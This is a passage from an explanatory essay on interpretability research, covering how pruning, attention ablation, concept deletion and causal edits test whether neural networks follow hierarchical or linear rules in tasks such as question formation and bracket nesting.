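The search itself may have created these subnetworks. Ahuja and colleagues used the answers to 100 separating sentences to choose the heads, and 48 switches have about 281 trillion possible settings, so some setting might produce almost any rule. As a control, they ran the same search on untrained networks with random weights, and it failed. This only partly answers the objection, because an untrained network can't form questions at all.

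For a better control, the researchers trained new models on the original 100,000 examples plus 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule. Within a few thousand steps, the whole network got every separating sentence right. The search for a linear subnetwork now failed, even with 128 combinations of search settings. The lowest score the researchers could reach was 25%, the score expected from guessing among the four auxiliaries.

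The reverse experiment added 10,000 training examples that fit only the linear rule. The whole network's accuracy on the separating sentences settled at 0%, and the search found no subnetwork that got both the ordinary and the separating sentences right. It sometimes found one that scored higher on the separating sentences but did badly on the ordinary ones. The search found a rule only in networks whose training data allowed it, so the search alone can't explain the subnetworks.

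The researchers trained every model from the start on the expanded data, so the unwanted subnetwork probably never formed. The experiments therefore don't show that extra examples can delete a rule a network has already learned. To test that, the researchers would have to further train a finished model containing both subnetworks on the separating examples, then repeat the search.

The picture of two competing subnetworks held for models with 4, 8 or 16 heads per layer, but in models with one head per layer the search on average found neither subnetwork. Those models still scored about 70% on the separating sentences, more than the 60% for models with four heads per layer. Ahuja and colleagues don't explain how the one-head models work. With so few heads to switch off, the search may have been unable to separate two rules that use the same components.

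Switching off most of the heads also changes what the remaining ones receive, so a subnetwork may behave differently alone than it does inside the full model. The pruning results show what each subnetwork can do by itself, but not how much it contributes when all the heads are on.

### Attention patterns that predict a rule without producing it

Li and colleagues studied what individual attention heads contribute in 79 question-forming models that differed essentially only in their random seeds. They looked for heads that single out the main auxiliary in ordinary sentences, where both rules give the same answer. They counted a head if, just before the model began the question, it placed more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of the sentences. They found at least one such head in 59 of the models.

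The heads helped to predict which rule a model would follow on separating sentences. The published rates imply that about 45 of the 59 models with such a head favoured the hierarchical rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. But when the researchers replaced the heads' attention with an even spread over the sentence, or with the average pattern, accuracy on the separating sentences changed by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 models still got every ordinary sentence right. The correlation therefore does not show that the head finds the auxiliary and the rest of the network moves it.

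In the same researchers' bracket models with two or three layers, some heads distinguished the places in a string where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, a violation that never occurs in a properly nested string. Of the models with such a head, 96% favoured the nesting rule over the counting rule. The researchers then spread every head's attention evenly. Models whose heads consistently attended to the violations became worse at nesting, as expected. Another type of head attended to violations or to the other positions depending on how the string ended. Models with that type became better at nesting, so these heads had interfered with the nesting rule even though their presence was a sign of it.

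Li and colleagues suggest that the interfering heads either are a side effect of learning to nest or malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They found that evening out the attention had large effects on the separating strings but lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average. Networks may have backup mechanisms that take over on familiar inputs. If so, a head can matter even if removing it changes nothing, and the null result for questions is weak evidence that the auxiliary-finding heads play no part.

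### The case for treating a rule as a summary

Given these complications, one option is to make no claim about the inside of the model. "The model follows the linear rule" is then shorthand for a pattern in its answers, and the statement is good if it predicts further answers. Philosophers of science call this general position instrumentalism, in contrast to realism, which holds that a successful theory describes things that exist. Li and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist. They treat hierarchical structure as part of their scientific model of the network and don't insist that a matching mechanism exists.

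The position has some support in how researchers explain behaviour at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Researchers can often explain the first without knowing the other two. For example, Ahuja and colleagues wrote two small grammars for their agreement task, one hierarchical and one linear, and calculated which better balanced simplicity against fit to the training data. With 120 types of sentence, the hierarchical grammar beat the linear one, and the trained models followed the hierarchical rule. With only 12 types, an even simpler grammar that allows any kind of word to follow any other beat both, and the models showed no preference between the two rules. The calculation explains the models' behaviour in terms of the data, and the researchers don't claim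 that the models contain either grammar.

A summary is enough to predict how a model will answer items like those in the test. It is less useful for new kinds of input, where two models with identical answers so far may answer differently. Instrumentalists can use internal evidence here too, as long as they treat it as a predictor. Li and colleagues tried to identify the nesting models among bracket models they had set aside. The number of layers and the other training settings were the best predictor when the set-aside models had familiar settings, but were hardly better than chance when the settings were new. Predictions from the heads still ranked a nesting model above a non-nesting one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

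If we treat the rule as a summary of the model's answers, we can't tell from it where to intervene to remove the rule, or whether a second rule could take over under other conditions. The pruning results show that such a takeover is a real possibility.

### Early tests of causation

The reply to instrumentalism is that researchers can edit a network's internal state and see whether its answers change as the proposed rule predicts. An early attempt shows how much the result depends on the editing tool. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) investigated whether image-recognition networks build complex concepts out of simpler ones. They invented 18 classes of picture, each with its own combination of shape, layout and edge. For example, a "dax" showed smooth ovals in a horizontal layout. They ran four tests on five networks.

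| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the right visual features determine the answer? | Change one feature in a picture and keep the rest | about 98% correct |
| Is "vertical" the same inside the network for ovals and rectangles? | Train a detector on some classes and use it on others | about 75% correct with little training variety, higher with more |
| Can "vertical" be removed without damaging "oval"? | Delete one feature from the internal numbers and look for the others | mostly yes |
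| Does the answer depend on the internal feature? | Delete the feature and see whether the network can still use it to tell classes apart | it still can, in every network |

The first test is the only one that uses just the networks' answers, and it is the closest to a substitution test. It partly succeeded. When the researchers gave each class its own colour in 99% of the training pictures, the accuracy of networks pretrained on other images fell to about 75% on pictures without this link, still far above the 5.6% expected from guessing.

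Only the fourth test bears on the computation. If a network recognises a dax by combining "oval", "horizontal" and "smooth", then deleting the layout should leave it unable to tell a dax from a class that differs only in layout. But in every network, accuracy on the deleted feature stayed far above chance, so the classification relied at least partly on information that the detectors had not found.

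Lovering and Pavlick give two possible explanations. The networks may store "horizontal ovals" as a separate unit, alongside the two individual features, and classify by that unit. Or the deletion may have been incomplete. Their tool trains a linear probe to detect a feature, then removes the direction the probe uses from the network's internal numbers. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, researchers normally repeat this until no linear probe can find the feature. Lovering and Pavlick report results after the first round, which removes the most salient direction for the feature. When they ran more rounds, accuracy fell for all the features, including ones they weren't trying to delete, so the networks still failed the test. Failing a test of this kind doesn't show that the networks lack the causal structure, and Lovering and Pavlick leave the question open.

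### Edits that predict a particular change

Later researchers have used edits that replace information instead of deleting it, which allows more specific predictions. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from a problem about word order. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one list of numbers per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same to it. They propose that networks combine each word with its role in the sentence, such as subject or object, and approximate the network's internal representation with

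E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Here fᵢ is a list of numbers for a word, rᵢ is a list for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. W and b rescale the sum to fit the network. The researchers adjust these values until the formula's output is close to the network's representation. They then replace that representation with the formula's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the same answers. The answers were largely the same in small networks that manipulate lists and in large language models on arithmetic, logic, code and language tasks.

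They also used the formula to make edits. For "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object. The model then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is a stronger test than deletion because damage alone is unlikely to produce one particular, sensible answer. The result shows that the model uses the roles, but it doesn't fully identify the rule. The formula describes the information that later parts of the network receive, and those parts could apply either the hierarchical or the linear rule to it.

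An edit can also switch a model from one rule to another. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies Transformers trained on several versions of the board game Othello with different rules for legal moves. Some openings are legal in two versions, so they don't show which game is being played. The researchers found a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two versions, and shifted those numbers along it. On new openings that also fit both versions, the shift changed which game's rules the model followed. One attention head had about ten times the effect of the next strongest. Unlike the question-forming models, these networks saw training examples that fit only one of the games, so training favoured keeping the rules apart.

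The most demanding edits test the size of the change as well as its direction. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examines models that infer a hidden cause from its effects, as a person might infer rain from a wet street and then expect wet roofs. The researchers located the model's degree of belief in the cause, but they consider this only a prerequisite for calling the computation Bayesian. If the model does reason this way, raising the belief should change its predictions about the cause and about other effects together, by amounts that follow from Bayes's rule. When they raised the belief directly, the changes came close to the predicted form. A model with an unrelated mechanism could pass this test by chance, but only if its changes matched the whole predicted curve.

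Conclusions drawn from editing a model's internals still require assumptions similar to those needed for conclusions drawn from its answers. Another mechanism might respond to the edit in the same way, the effect might not extend to other inputs, and the edit might cause the behaviour by putting the network into a state that never otherwise occurs. Li and colleagues compare this last problem to gene editing, where a precise cut can activate a gene that suppresses tumours. Cells in which that gene is defective then survive more often, which distorts the results.

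An edit that changes a model's answers, and does so again on fresh examples of the same kind, may still fail on inputs of a different form, which is easy to overlook. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) therefore treats an edit's effect, its repetition on new examples, and its transfer to a new form of input as three separate findings. In the bracket models, a quarter of the heads that adjust their attention to the end of the string attended to the wrong positions on the separating strings, which distinguish the two rules. A description of what they do that was correct for ordinary strings would have been wrong for these.
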